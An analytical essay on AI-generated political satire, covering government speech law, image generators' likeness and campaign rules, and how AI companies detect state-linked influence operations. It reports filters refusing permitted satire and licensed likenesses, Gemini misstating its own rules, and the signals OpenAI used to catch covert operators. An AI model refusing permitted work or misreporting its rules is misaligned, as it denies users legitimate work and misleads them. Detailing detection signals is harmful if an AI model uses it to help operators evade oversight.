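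Courts may also have to decide whether a post is the government's. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a case about officials who block critics on social media, the Supreme Court held that a post counts as the state's if the official had authority to speak for the state and claimed to be using that authority. A meme on the White House account easily qualifies. Trump's own Truth Social account is less clear, though the White House's description of it as his direct line to Americans makes it look official.

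#### Who pays for the joke

Since the early 1950s, Congress has barred agencies from spending money on domestic "publicity or propaganda" that it hasn't authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applies this ban to self-promotion, purely partisan material and publicity that hides its government source. In 2005 the GAO found that the Education Department had broken the rule by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its school policy without telling his audience about the payment. In 2015 it faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for a clean water message that supporters' social media accounts sent out without naming the agency as the author.

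The White House posts its memes under its own name, so the rule against hidden sources doesn't apply to them. The rule against partisan material probably doesn't cover the sombrero video, because the GAO generally asks whether material has any connection with official business, and the video was about a government shutdown. The GAO also can't punish anyone, and a generated picture costs almost nothing to make.

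Another law, the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, long kept American broadcasts for foreign audiences away from the American public. Congress relaxed it in 2012, and it never covered the White House.

#### Why the target's position differs

Unlike a citizen who mocks the president, a government may be prosecuting the person it mocks. After Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, the White House posted an altered picture that showed her in tears. People who saw it could later have sat on her jury. A judge can question jurors about such a picture, but only if the case reaches trial.

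She would also find it harder to sue the government than a private person who had made the same fake. She could sue a private person for defamation if she could show that the picture harmed her reputation. As a public figure, she might also have to prove actual malice, but whoever altered the photograph knew that the tears were false. If she sued the federal government, the court would probably never consider those questions, because Congress hasn't allowed libel suits against the government. If an official made the picture as part of the job, the government can usually take the official's place in the lawsuit, and the claim then fails.

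The Constitution offers Levy Armstrong little help. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent about 800 shops a flyer that included a man's photograph under the heading "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone didn't violate his right to due process. Levy Armstrong could instead argue that the picture was retaliation for her activism, but judges are reluctant to treat words or images as retaliation unless they come with a threat or a penalty.

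Defenders of this arrangement can reply that voters are the proper check on what a government says, and that officials would be timid if every insult could lead to a lawsuit. These arguments are stronger when the government insults a senator with a press office than when it insults someone under arrest, especially someone most voters dislike.

Germany is stricter about how ministers use their office. In 2015 its education minister, Johanna Wanka, used the ministry's website to call for a "red card" for the far-right party AfD. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that she had violated the party's right to equal treatment, because ministers must stay neutral between parties when they use official resources. She could have made the same remark in her capacity as an ordinary politician, without using those resources.

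### The rules by speaker

The table covers American law.

| Speaker | What the law permits | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private citizen | Almost all mockery of politicians | Labels on some election fakes in a few states | How far states can require labels on believable satire |
| Foreign state, openly | Posts from abroad, which Americans may watch and share | Agents in the US must register and label; companies can't make new work for Iran's government without permission | Whether any Iran licence covers a generator |
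| Foreign state, covertly | Americans may still watch and share the content | The same duties, though operators abroad are largely out of reach | Whether the government may restrict content because its source is hidden |
| Own government | Ridicule of citizens and one-sided messages | No threats to silence critics; agencies can't hide that they are the source of publicity they fund | When a president's personal post is official, and whether a faked picture can count as retaliation |

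## What do the companies' current rules say?

OpenAI, Google, SpaceXSI and Midjourney all let users depict living leaders, at least in some styles, but none explicitly exempts political satire from its general rules. They ban deception, harassment or offensive pictures in broad terms, and use filters and staff to decide which jokes those bans cover. OpenAI and Midjourney also prohibit campaign material. None of the four refuses governments as customers.

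OpenAI's written rules matter more than they used to. In April 2025 the company announced that it would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025). Instead, it would restrict political uses in its terms of service and monitor how people used the models.

### Four sets of rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and cover all its products. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has applied since 14 August. The *Community Guidelines* for the image generator Midjourney are undated. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* and a Google Cloud guide to the filters on Veo, Google's video model, give further details.

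| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May users depict a living leader? | Yes, but not without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Yes, but not "in order to deceive" without disclosure | Yes, but not in "a defamatory manner" or "a false light" | Yes, but not in "offensive or inflammatory images" |
| Does realism matter? | Yes | Not in the policy, but Veo's filter rejects "photorealistic" prominent people | Only if the picture deceives | The rules don't mention it |
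| Is satire an exception? | No | No, but Google "may make exceptions" for art | No | No |
| Does the company ban campaigning? | Yes, if it is "scaled" | No | No | Yes |
| Does it ban governments or influence operations? | It bans election interference, and intelligence work without approval | It bans misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" | It bans "espionage" and "creating fake accounts" | It bans "misinformation or disinformation" |
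| Can the person depicted opt out? | OpenAI offered public figures a form in 2025 | No, but they can complain afterwards | The policy offers no opt-out | The guidelines offer no opt-out |

OpenAI's rules are the most permissive toward a cartoon of the president as a crying toddler, because nobody could mistake it for a real event. OpenAI also bans harassment, but one cartoon of a president hardly counts as that. Google bans "the insulting of others", which fits the cartoon fairly well, so its maker has to rely on the exception for art. Midjourney's guidelines tell users to avoid pictures of people on toilets, and the company allows the toddler cartoon only if it doesn't consider it offensive or inflammatory.

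SpaceXSI's ban on portraying someone in a "false light" borrows a term from American privacy law, where it means publicity that gives a misleading and highly offensive impression of a person. A cartoon of a politician as a toddler would probably be safe in court, but a moderator who took the phrase literally could ban almost any caricature.

Runway, which makes a video generator, may be stricter than all four. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), last updated on 6 March, aims to "enable creative expression". But according to ConductAtlas, which publishes automated summaries of companies' terms, Runway forbids users to generate anyone's likeness or voice without permission. If Runway applies this rule literally, a comedian would need the president's permission to make a satirical video that uses his likeness or voice.

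Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers in designated countries to get authorisation before they run an advert about a political figure on its platforms, whoever made the advert. News publishers that Meta recognises are exempt. Someone would need this authorisation to promote the toddler cartoon as a paid advert, but not to post it.

China bans AI content that undermines the state, so Chinese companies have less freedom to set their own rules on leaders. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, a guide for customers who use several companies' models through one service, covers image models from ByteDance and American companies. It describes Google's as the most restrictive on offer and lists "certain political figures" among the common reasons requests are blocked.

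### How OpenAI came to allow public figures

ChatGPT used to refuse requests for pictures of public figures, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*. OpenAI relaxed its rules in March 2025, when it launched an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. It did so even though its *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) warned that this design brought abilities and risks that its older generator, DALL·E, didn't have.

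Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing specific harms. Jang argued that employees of an AI lab shouldn't decide what everyone else may create. Jang also argued that they are bad at predicting what people will do with a new tool, and that they tend to overlook the downside of refusing because nobody sees the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents.

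Jang particularly criticized asking whether better memes are worth having if someone could use them to hurt people. Jang wrote that this question means small everyday pleasures have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. This is a good argument for allowing the toddler cartoon, which may have no value beyond making a few friends laugh.

Jang admitted that, for public figures, the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can blur. OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to need special treatment, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict.

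The opt-out fits badly with the rest of Jang's reasoning. If OpenAI's staff shouldn't decide which jokes people may make, it is odd to give that decision to the joke's target, who has a much stronger motive to refuse.

By July 2025 the opt-out looked narrower than Jang had described. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offered the opt-out form only to "public figures". It also told users not to edit a picture of any real person without explicit consent. A user could therefore type a request for an image of the president as a crying toddler, but couldn't make one from an uploaded press photograph without his consent.

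The current usage policies don't mention satire. Their main rule on likenesses depends on whether the person consented and whether viewers could mistake the result for real, so a user needs a leader's permission to make a believable fake but not an obvious cartoon.

OpenAI came closest to explicitly allowing satire shortly before the American midterm elections. On 20 October 2026, it updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to say that requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, would now produce cartoons instead of realistic images. OpenAI wanted to stop people from mistaking an imagined scene for evidence while still allowing "illustrations and social commentary".

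This safeguard works well for a scene such as officials stuffing a ballot box, which is far more dangerous as a fake photograph than as a drawing. It doesn't help with a false polling date, which is just as misleading in a cartoon, and OpenAI still bans such cartoons. It also covers only elections, so it wouldn't turn a realistic picture of a president sobbing at a summit into a drawing.

### Sora and Martin Luther King Jr.

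OpenAI set stricter rules for Sora 2, the video model it released on 30 September 2025, because video is more realistic than a still picture and adds movement and sound. Users could record their own face and voice as a "cameo", later called a "character", and choose who could put it in videos. By March 2026 OpenAI was trying to block depictions of all public figures except those who had recorded themselves in this way.

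The feature let people see every video of themselves, including other people's drafts, and delete any they disliked. They could also turn on a setting that limited embarrassing depictions. A politician who joined could therefore allow flattering videos and delete the jokes.

OpenAI's rules for Sora were looser at the start. *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, an NPR report on Michigan Public, says the app let people make videos of many celebrities and historical figures without consent, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the app would stop allowing such portrayals by default and would let rights holders opt in.

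Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused the best-known dispute. Some showed a realistic King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police or acting out racial stereotypes. King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop, and his estate complained. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and the estate announced a block on depictions of King.

In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but concluded that public figures or their families should have the final say over their likenesses.

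The block is easy to defend because a video of King shoplifting criticises nothing he did or believed, and its realism insults his family without making a point. But the principle in the statement also covers living politicians. If OpenAI applied it consistently, nobody could use its tools to draw the president as a toddler without his agreement. American courts took the opposite view when Jerry Falwell objected to the Campari parody.

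In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, with exceptions for news and public affairs. OpenAI therefore probably gave families more control over political jokes than the law required.

The Sora website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end of developer access. The Sora rules on consent and on King ended with the product. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the closure to a shortage of computing power, so the closure isn't evidence that the likeness rules failed.

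### What an opt-out would do for a ruler

If Turkey's president used OpenAI's 2025 form to opt out of being depicted, and the company accepted his request, users everywhere would lose the ability to depict him, including Germans and Americans, whose laws let them mock him. OpenAI's guidance made no exception for heads of state or for cartoons. He wouldn't have to persuade a court or show that any picture had harmed him. The leaders who most dislike mockery would have the strongest reason to opt out, leaving the more tolerant ones as targets.

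An opt-out is simple, and it protects a politician from fake confessions and sexual images without requiring anyone to judge each picture. Satirists can also use another company's generator or draw by hand. But OpenAI already bans intimate images without consent and likenesses that could confuse people, so an opt-out for a head of state would mainly add a ban on pictures that break no other rule, which are the ones satirists have the best claim to make.

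According to Google's help page on likeness complaints, an adult who finds an image or video of themselves made in the Gemini app without their consent can file a complaint by uploading it and confirming their identity with a selfie. Google then checks whether its own tools made the content. If it upholds the complaint, it may restrict or block the responsible user's account.

A leader can't use this process to block all pictures of themselves in advance, and the selfie check makes it hard for an aide to file complaints in bulk. But the complaint page doesn't mention caricature or satire, so a user can't tell how Google would treat a complaint about an obvious joke. The process also doesn't remove content, so a satirist could lose their account after a successful complaint while the cartoon stayed online.

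### Bans on deception that don't define it

All four companies forbid some form of deception, but they describe it differently. Google's ban on impersonation "in order to deceive" depends on the user's intent, while OpenAI's ban on likenesses that "could confuse authenticity" depends on how a viewer might react. OpenAI doesn't specify whether that viewer is a typical adult, a child, or someone who sees only a cropped copy.

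The companies' rules could apply differently to the White House's sombrero video, which includes a deepfaked Chuck Schumer. Its makers could tell Google that they were joking and never intended to deceive anyone. Under OpenAI's wording, that defense wouldn't help them if Schumer's cloned voice could confuse a viewer. SpaceXSI bans "deceptively impersonating a real person", which could refer to either the maker's intention or the effect on viewers.

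OpenAI's test is easier to apply to a picture because a reviewer can't see what the user intended, but it is more likely to catch realistic spoofs that few people would believe. Google's test protects those spoofs, but it also gives anyone caught with a convincing fake an excuse that is hard to disprove.

SpaceXSI's rules have become much more detailed. In January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covered privacy and publicity rights in a single line and didn't mention "false light" or deceptive impersonation. In January 2026, after widespread criticism over sexualised images of women and children, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The August 2026 policy bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". Neither measure makes an exception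 for jokes, so a cartoonist probably couldn't use Grok to show a president in a bikini.

A company's rules can also incorporate foreign insult laws indirectly. SpaceXSI prohibits content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction", and Google tells users not to break applicable law. A user in Istanbul who makes a cartoon of Turkey's president as a toddler could therefore violate both policies, though neither mentions insulting a head of state. The wording leaves unclear which country's law applies when a German makes the cartoon and a Turk reposts it.

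A ban on deception also doesn't cover persuasion that deceives nobody. A Hungarian Facebook page called "Not our war" posted AI videos of fathers and husbands sent to die at the front. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) argues that such videos can shape public feeling without being fully deceptive. WITNESS wrote the comment for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, in a case about an AI video of a Hungarian politician.

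That is also true of most anti-war films. A company that banned emotional political videos would stop ordinary citizens as well as governments from making them. If the real objection is to a hidden sponsor, a rule about what a video shows is the wrong way to address it.

### Campaigns and governments

OpenAI defines political campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule covers text, sound and pictures, and applies to every user. A consultant may ask ChatGPT to suggest slogans or help with a speech that a candidate will deliver, but not to produce personalised messages for different groups of voters, even if a person checks each message.

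OpenAI says these limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. They seem to allow a single cartoon of a candidate, because one picture would not normally count as "scaled", but OpenAI doesn't say how many cartoons would make a campaign.

The definition also misses a lot of state propaganda. Iran's Lego-style videos were about a war, and the "Tech and Tariffs" cartoons were about trade, so neither clearly campaigned for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's explanation of the campaign rule also bans fake comments and other "astroturfed activity", meaning organised messages that pose as the work of ordinary citizens, and its election policy prohibits deception about where AI-generated content came from. These rules would cover a hidden network of fake accounts, but an embassy that posts a cartoon under its own name may not break any of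 them.

The newest rule about governments, in the November 2026 policies, requires approval for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes". Whether approval is needed depends on the user's purpose, not their employer. The requests for risk assessments of protests in the "Tech and Tariffs" case would probably need approval, but a press officer's cartoon about tariffs might not.

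OpenAI can also exempt chosen partners from some of its rules, after considering who they are, what they want to do and what safeguards they have. Its published example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The company would need to be careful with any exemption for persuasive material, because satirists could reasonably object if a friendly government were allowed to do what they couldn't.

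Midjourney's campaign ban is shorter and much broader. Users may not make images for political campaigns "or to try to influence the outcome of an election". A student who uses Midjourney to draw a candidate as a toddler the week before a vote, hoping to turn voters against that candidate, is breaking this rule. Many newspaper cartoonists would also break it if they used Midjourney for their work.

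These bans look increasingly out of step with how politicians behave. Columbia Journalism Review described one week in 2025 when Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, ran an advert with AI images of himself, Trump mocked the Democratic leaders, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied with videos portraying JD Vance as a cartoonish oaf. It noted that many platforms would probably have treated Cuomo's advert as a controversial breach of their standards a year earlier. A ban by one company may now do little more than lead campaigns to use another company's generator.

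### When the filters follow different rules

Google's filters are stricter than its published policy. The policy lets users imitate a real person if they disclose it or don't mean to deceive, but Google Cloud lists a "celebrity" filter on Veo that rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people, and it has a similar filter for images. The Veo guide refers to an allowlist of approved projects, so a studio with Google's approval might be able to make a realistic spoof that a student could not.

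A video model may refuse to depict a real person even if that person has licensed their likeness. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer complained that a newer Google video model had rejected pictures of an artist who had signed an agreement with the developer's company.

Google's filters are also sometimes looser than its stated rules. Quartz's *Gemini AI’s new trick* reports that when Google added a tool to Gemini that turns photographs into short videos, it said users couldn't use pictures of politicians. But when a reviewer for Digital Camera World tested Gemini's photo editing, it refused a written request for a photo of Trump, then produced a recognisable Trump when given his official portrait. This is the reverse of OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, which allowed written requests for public figures but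 prohibited editing their photographs without consent.

When the reviewer asked Gemini why it had refused, it said it couldn't create images of recognisable people. Neither Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* nor its prohibited use policy contains such a rule. A chatbot's account of its own rules isn't reliable evidence of what they are. The test was informal and Google may have changed the system since, but an Iranian embassy shared an anti-Trump video that carried Google's watermark.

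OpenAI is less visibly inconsistent about religious satire. Its usage policies don't ban it, but its safety tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5 listed "religious satire" among the things the system should guard against, in a mixed category with religious figures and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". With the Sunburst version of the model, the checks blocked 23.9% of the prompts in this category, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those were satire. The system could therefore refuse to draw a cartoon of a greedy bishop even though no published rule bans it.

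Painters may have a similar problem. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 proposed that the company distinguish traditional fine art from photorealistic images when it judges requests for images of public figures. The proposal suggests that the current rules don't work well for artists, though one user's post doesn't show how often ChatGPT refuses such paintings.

Midjourney has gone further and blocked particular leaders by name. In March 2024, during the American presidential campaign, Associated Press journalists asked it for an image of Trump and Joe Biden shaking hands at the beach. As PBS reported, they got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, and a second attempt triggered an abuse alert. The general rules would have allowed the picture, since it was neither deceptive nor insulting.

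Midjourney's founder, David Holz, explained the change by saying the company would "have to put our foot down on it a bit", according to GZERO. A few weeks earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tried to make election disinformation with several popular image generators, succeeding in 41% of attempts overall and 65% of those with Midjourney. Its examples included Biden ill in a hospital bed, a box of ballots in a dumpster and Trump in a jail cell. The Trump image could be disinformation or a political joke, depending on the style and caption, and a block on his name stops both.

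Midjourney's current guidelines don't mention either man, or China's leader, Xi Jinping, whom Midjourney reportedly blocked users from depicting even before the 2024 election. Temporarily blocking both candidates in an election at least treats rivals alike, but a block on Xi alone would have protected him from caricature, without his having to request it, while other leaders had no such protection.

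Companies seldom publish their decisions against people who mock politicians, so the clearest example comes from a user. Futurism reported that in May 2023 Midjourney banned the maker of realistic pictures showing Trump and other politicians cheating on their wives. The maker described the series as a warning that AI would "revolutionize the blackmail industry", but each picture looked like evidence of an affair, and anyone could have reposted it without the warning. Midjourney's current guidelines would still justify the ban, because they prohibit pictures of real people that someone "could" use to defame them, whatever the maker intended.

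## Can a generator tell that a government is asking?

A single request almost never shows who is behind it. OpenAI has caught state-linked users by studying everything their accounts did and finding where the output later appeared. Other government users use generators openly. The US Department of Homeland Security publishes a list of the generators it uses, so their makers know that it is a customer.

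### What gave the tariff cartoonists away

OpenAI banned the accounts behind the "Tech and Tariffs" cartoons and published the case on 1 June 2026. Most of the signs that exposed the accounts have an innocent explanation on their own.

| What the accounts did | Who else might do it |
|---|---|
| Wrote in Simplified Chinese through VPNs | Almost any user in mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access |
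| Asked for cartoons of Trump without Xi | Any critic of Trump's tariffs |
| Ordered short, chatty comments in bulk | A marketing agency |
| Asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and police incidents | A researcher, though seldom as routine work |
| Called their social media accounts a "water army" and asked for content that would benefit China | Hardly anyone outside such a campaign |
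| Made comments and cartoons that apparently fake X accounts then posted | Someone whose work the fake accounts had copied |

OpenAI based its conclusion on these indicators "taken together". A reviewer who saw only the cartoons would have had no reason to suspect that a government was involved.

Some of the best evidence came from outside ChatGPT. The X accounts that posted the cartoons had ties to a second group, whose members falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Accounts from both groups once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

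The second group was attacking OpenAI, the company investigating it. Much of OpenAI's case relies on private prompts that outsiders can't check. X's suspensions give some independent support for the claim that the accounts were fake, but not for the link to China's government.

The full report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes another group of accounts that made comic strips. The accounts' operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked for strips, based on real reporting by a regional American newspaper, that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted the strips beside links to real news stories.

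ChatGPT made these strips but refused when the same people asked it to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The difference was in the content, since personal attacks look abusive whoever requests them, while a comic about electricity prices looks like ordinary politics.

### Why guessing from one prompt fails

Suppose a company judges each request as it arrives. Users send one million requests to mock politicians, and 0.1% of these come from state-linked actors. A detector catches 90% of the state-linked requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are invented.

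| | State-linked | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900, or about 8%, are correct. The rest fall on ordinary people. The detector correctly clears 99% of ordinary requests, but there are 999 of those for every state-linked one, so a 1% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

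The result depends heavily on how common state-linked requests are. If they made up 1% of all requests, about 48% of the flags would be right. If they made up 0.01%, fewer than 1% would be. At the original share of 0.1%, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% for half its flags to be right.

A real detector that used only the prompt would probably do much worse than this imaginary one. It could identify state-linked users only when they write differently from everyone else, and they can learn to write like other users.

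The false alarms would also fall disproportionately on exiles and dissidents. A detector that looked for Chinese or Persian prompts and VPNs would flag many of them, because they use the same languages and often need VPNs. They are also among the people with the strongest reasons to mock the governments the company is worried about.

### What an account's history adds

An account's history helps because it gives the company a second test. Suppose the company checks each flagged request against the account's other activity. This check also catches 90% of state-linked requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would flag about 810 of the 900 state-linked requests already flagged and about 100 of the 9,990 ordinary ones, so about 89% of the requests flagged by both tests would be state-linked.

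But the two tests together miss 190 of the 1,000 state-linked requests, compared with 100 for one test alone. The improvement also depends on the signs being independent, and they often aren't. A user in mainland China who writes in Simplified Chinese will nearly always need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, so the VPN adds little information beyond the language. A request to assess the risk of a protest adds more, since most people who want a cartoon of Trump never ask for such an assessment.

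Finding the output in public can add further evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts with ties to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to split the tweets across separate accounts, but OpenAI could not confirm how the text reached them.

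Reviewing whole accounts also suits these operations because a network may order hundreds of comments and pictures through a few accounts, so one decision can stop them all. Reviewers can wait for more evidence instead of deciding in the seconds before a picture appears, but by then the early cartoons are already circulating.

This approach works best against careless people. In both Chinese cases from June 2026, the users gave ChatGPT their internal work reports to edit. OpenAI's cases include only the users it caught. It doesn't publish how many innocent accounts its investigators suspect or ban by mistake, so outsiders can't calculate how often its account reviews are right.

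Account review also intrudes on privacy. To find state-linked users, the company has to examine users' political requests, including those of people who could be imprisoned for what they asked for. Checking a single prompt intrudes less but is far less accurate.

Google has published even less about its evidence. On 12 February 2026, it reported that actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were using Gemini to produce "political satire and propaganda", some of it for printed posters. It disabled their accounts and other assets. Google gave no examples of the satire and said it had not found the content in circulation, so outsiders have no material to check its findings against.

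Google also used what it learned to improve its automated filters and to train Gemini to refuse "this type of misuse". This makes sense for requests to run fake accounts but is riskier for satire, because the reasons the accounts were suspicious may not have appeared in the jokes. If Gemini is trained on the jokes, it could start refusing similar ones from ordinary users.

### What a refusal achieved in Japan

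In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a six-part plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included negative comments about her, accusations of far-right sympathies, and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents.

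ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. It could tell that the request was dishonest without knowing who the user was, because the request involved inventing foreign residents. A request for one cartoon of Takaichi would have contained no such sign of dishonesty.

At the end of October the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six original themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and listed hashtags the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for one of them, which means "right-wing symbiont", and found it beside memes mocking Takaichi on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated. None seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

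The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but apparently didn't stop the campaign, and may not even have delayed it, since the hashtag was in use within about two weeks. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the campaign probably used Chinese models running on local machines. That is plausible, because the user's other reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. But OpenAI did not identify the tool that made the memes, and people could have finished the plan without any AI.

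The campaign flopped, though probably not because of the refusal. By late November none of its YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. Those takedowns and the lack of any real audience are likelier causes. The Rybar tweets suggest how much an audience matters. Investigators found six, all from one prompt. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

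OpenAI learned far more from the user's return than from the original request. The user had been asking ChatGPT to edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 people in a single province did this work. If OpenAI had closed the account at the first refusal, it might never have seen the later report on Takaichi. But leaving the account open also meant that ChatGPT could keep editing reports for people who harassed dissidents. OpenAI didn't say when it banned the user or whether it had delayed the ban to watch them.

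The evidence that this user worked with Chinese police is stronger than the evidence about the tariff cartoonists. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that the evidence comes from a single account and that people can exaggerate in reports to their bosses, but several of the user's claims matched public posts. For example, the user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal information. OpenAI had already found a site with that name in its logo in 2024 and connected it to Spamouflage, a network that Meta had traced to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

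### A customer that gives its name

The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agency ICE, has publicly disclosed that it uses AI generators. A memorandum from the White House budget office required it to publish an inventory of its AI tools, which it did on 28 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory lists Google's video generator Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly for editing "images, videos or other public affairs materials". The department estimated that it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for the tools.

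GovTech's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, a republished MIT Technology Review article, called this the first concrete evidence that the department used such generators for public content. Its agencies had been posting a lot of material in support of mass deportation, including a celebration of "Christmas after mass deportations", pictures of people they had arrested and recruitment adverts. Some of the videos looked AI-generated.

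The inventory doesn't show that any of these posts came from Veo or Firefly, or that the department used either tool to ridicule anyone. Public affairs material could just as well mean a safety video about hurricanes. The entry is less unusual than it sounds, because other agencies fill in the same row. OSHRC, a small federal commission that hears workplace safety disputes, listed Microsoft 365 for the same purpose in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). The row gives Firefly as a sample answer and has space for a product name and a range of licences, but not for the contract's terms or what the agency made.

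Google and Adobe know who this customer is, so the question is what the contract allows. It could let the department make recruitment videos but forbid realistic pictures of people under arrest, or require a visible label on every clip. It could also leave such decisions to the department. Google's public rules don't settle this, because they don't bar governments from making persuasive material. Google, Adobe and the department did not immediately answer MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

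Even when the customer is known, a particular video can be hard to trace. Adobe offers a mark that shows a video is AI-made, but the mark can disappear when someone uploads the file to another site. GovTech says it is "impossible to verify" which company's tool made a given post. That is a little too strong for Google's tools, because a SynthID watermark can reveal their use. A missing watermark, however, wouldn't prove that a video came from somewhere else. A press officer who used a personal account instead of the department's licence would look like any other customer.

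More than 140 current and former Google employees and more than 30 from Adobe had been pressing the companies to speak out against ICE and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti on 24 January. They objected to what the agency does, so better detection of government requests would not satisfy them.

### The Lego channel that YouTube removed

YouTube doesn't see the prompts behind a video, but it does see the channel, its links and its behaviour over time. Even so, it hasn't explained what Explosive Media did wrong. YouTube suspended the studio's channel on 27 March 2026 and confirmed on 15 April that it had terminated it, according to Mothership's *YouTube terminates Explosive Media channel that makes Lego-themed AI videos mocking Trump* (2026). In the fullest statement, reported in Middle East Eye's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos*, a spokesperson said that "upon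 review" the channel had broken the rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, without saying how.

The studio complained that YouTube had taken the channel down "again for 'violent content'", as quoted in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (Combs, 2026). YouTube's published explanation doesn't mention violence.

The rules that YouTube cited cover, among other things, misleading thumbnails, comment spam, financial scams and unauthorised use of other people's content (The National, 2026), and they also apply to links. The studio did ask its audience for cryptocurrency, but the appeal that The National described came on 15 April, well after the suspension.

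The studio's claim to be independent while Iran's government was a customer may also have been deceptive. But according to The Jerusalem Post, the studio's spokesman admitted in a BBC interview on 11 April, two weeks after the suspension, that the government was a customer. YouTube might have had its own evidence by March, or used the interview in its later review, but it has claimed neither. Canada's analysis linking the studio to an Iranian politician doesn't show what YouTube knew.

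Google also lists the influence operations it removes from its services. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) includes a single YouTube channel linked to Iran, which Google terminated in March. The channel posted in English and Farsi, supported Iran and criticised Israel and the United States. This description fits Explosive Media, but it also fits many other channels, and the bulletin doesn't name the one removed. If the entry refers to the studio, Google told the public that the problem was spam or deception while listing the channel in its bulletin as part of a state-linked operation.

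Iran's government objected that the removal silenced satire. According to ScheerPost (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei accused YouTube of trying to "suppress the truth" and described the channel as independent. He made the complaint two days after the BBC broadcast the studio's admission, while his government was blocking most Iranians' internet access. That made him a poor advocate for free speech, but the objection deserves consideration regardless of who made it. The videos mocked the president of the country where YouTube is based, and satirists who don't work for a government would want to know which rule to avoid breaking.

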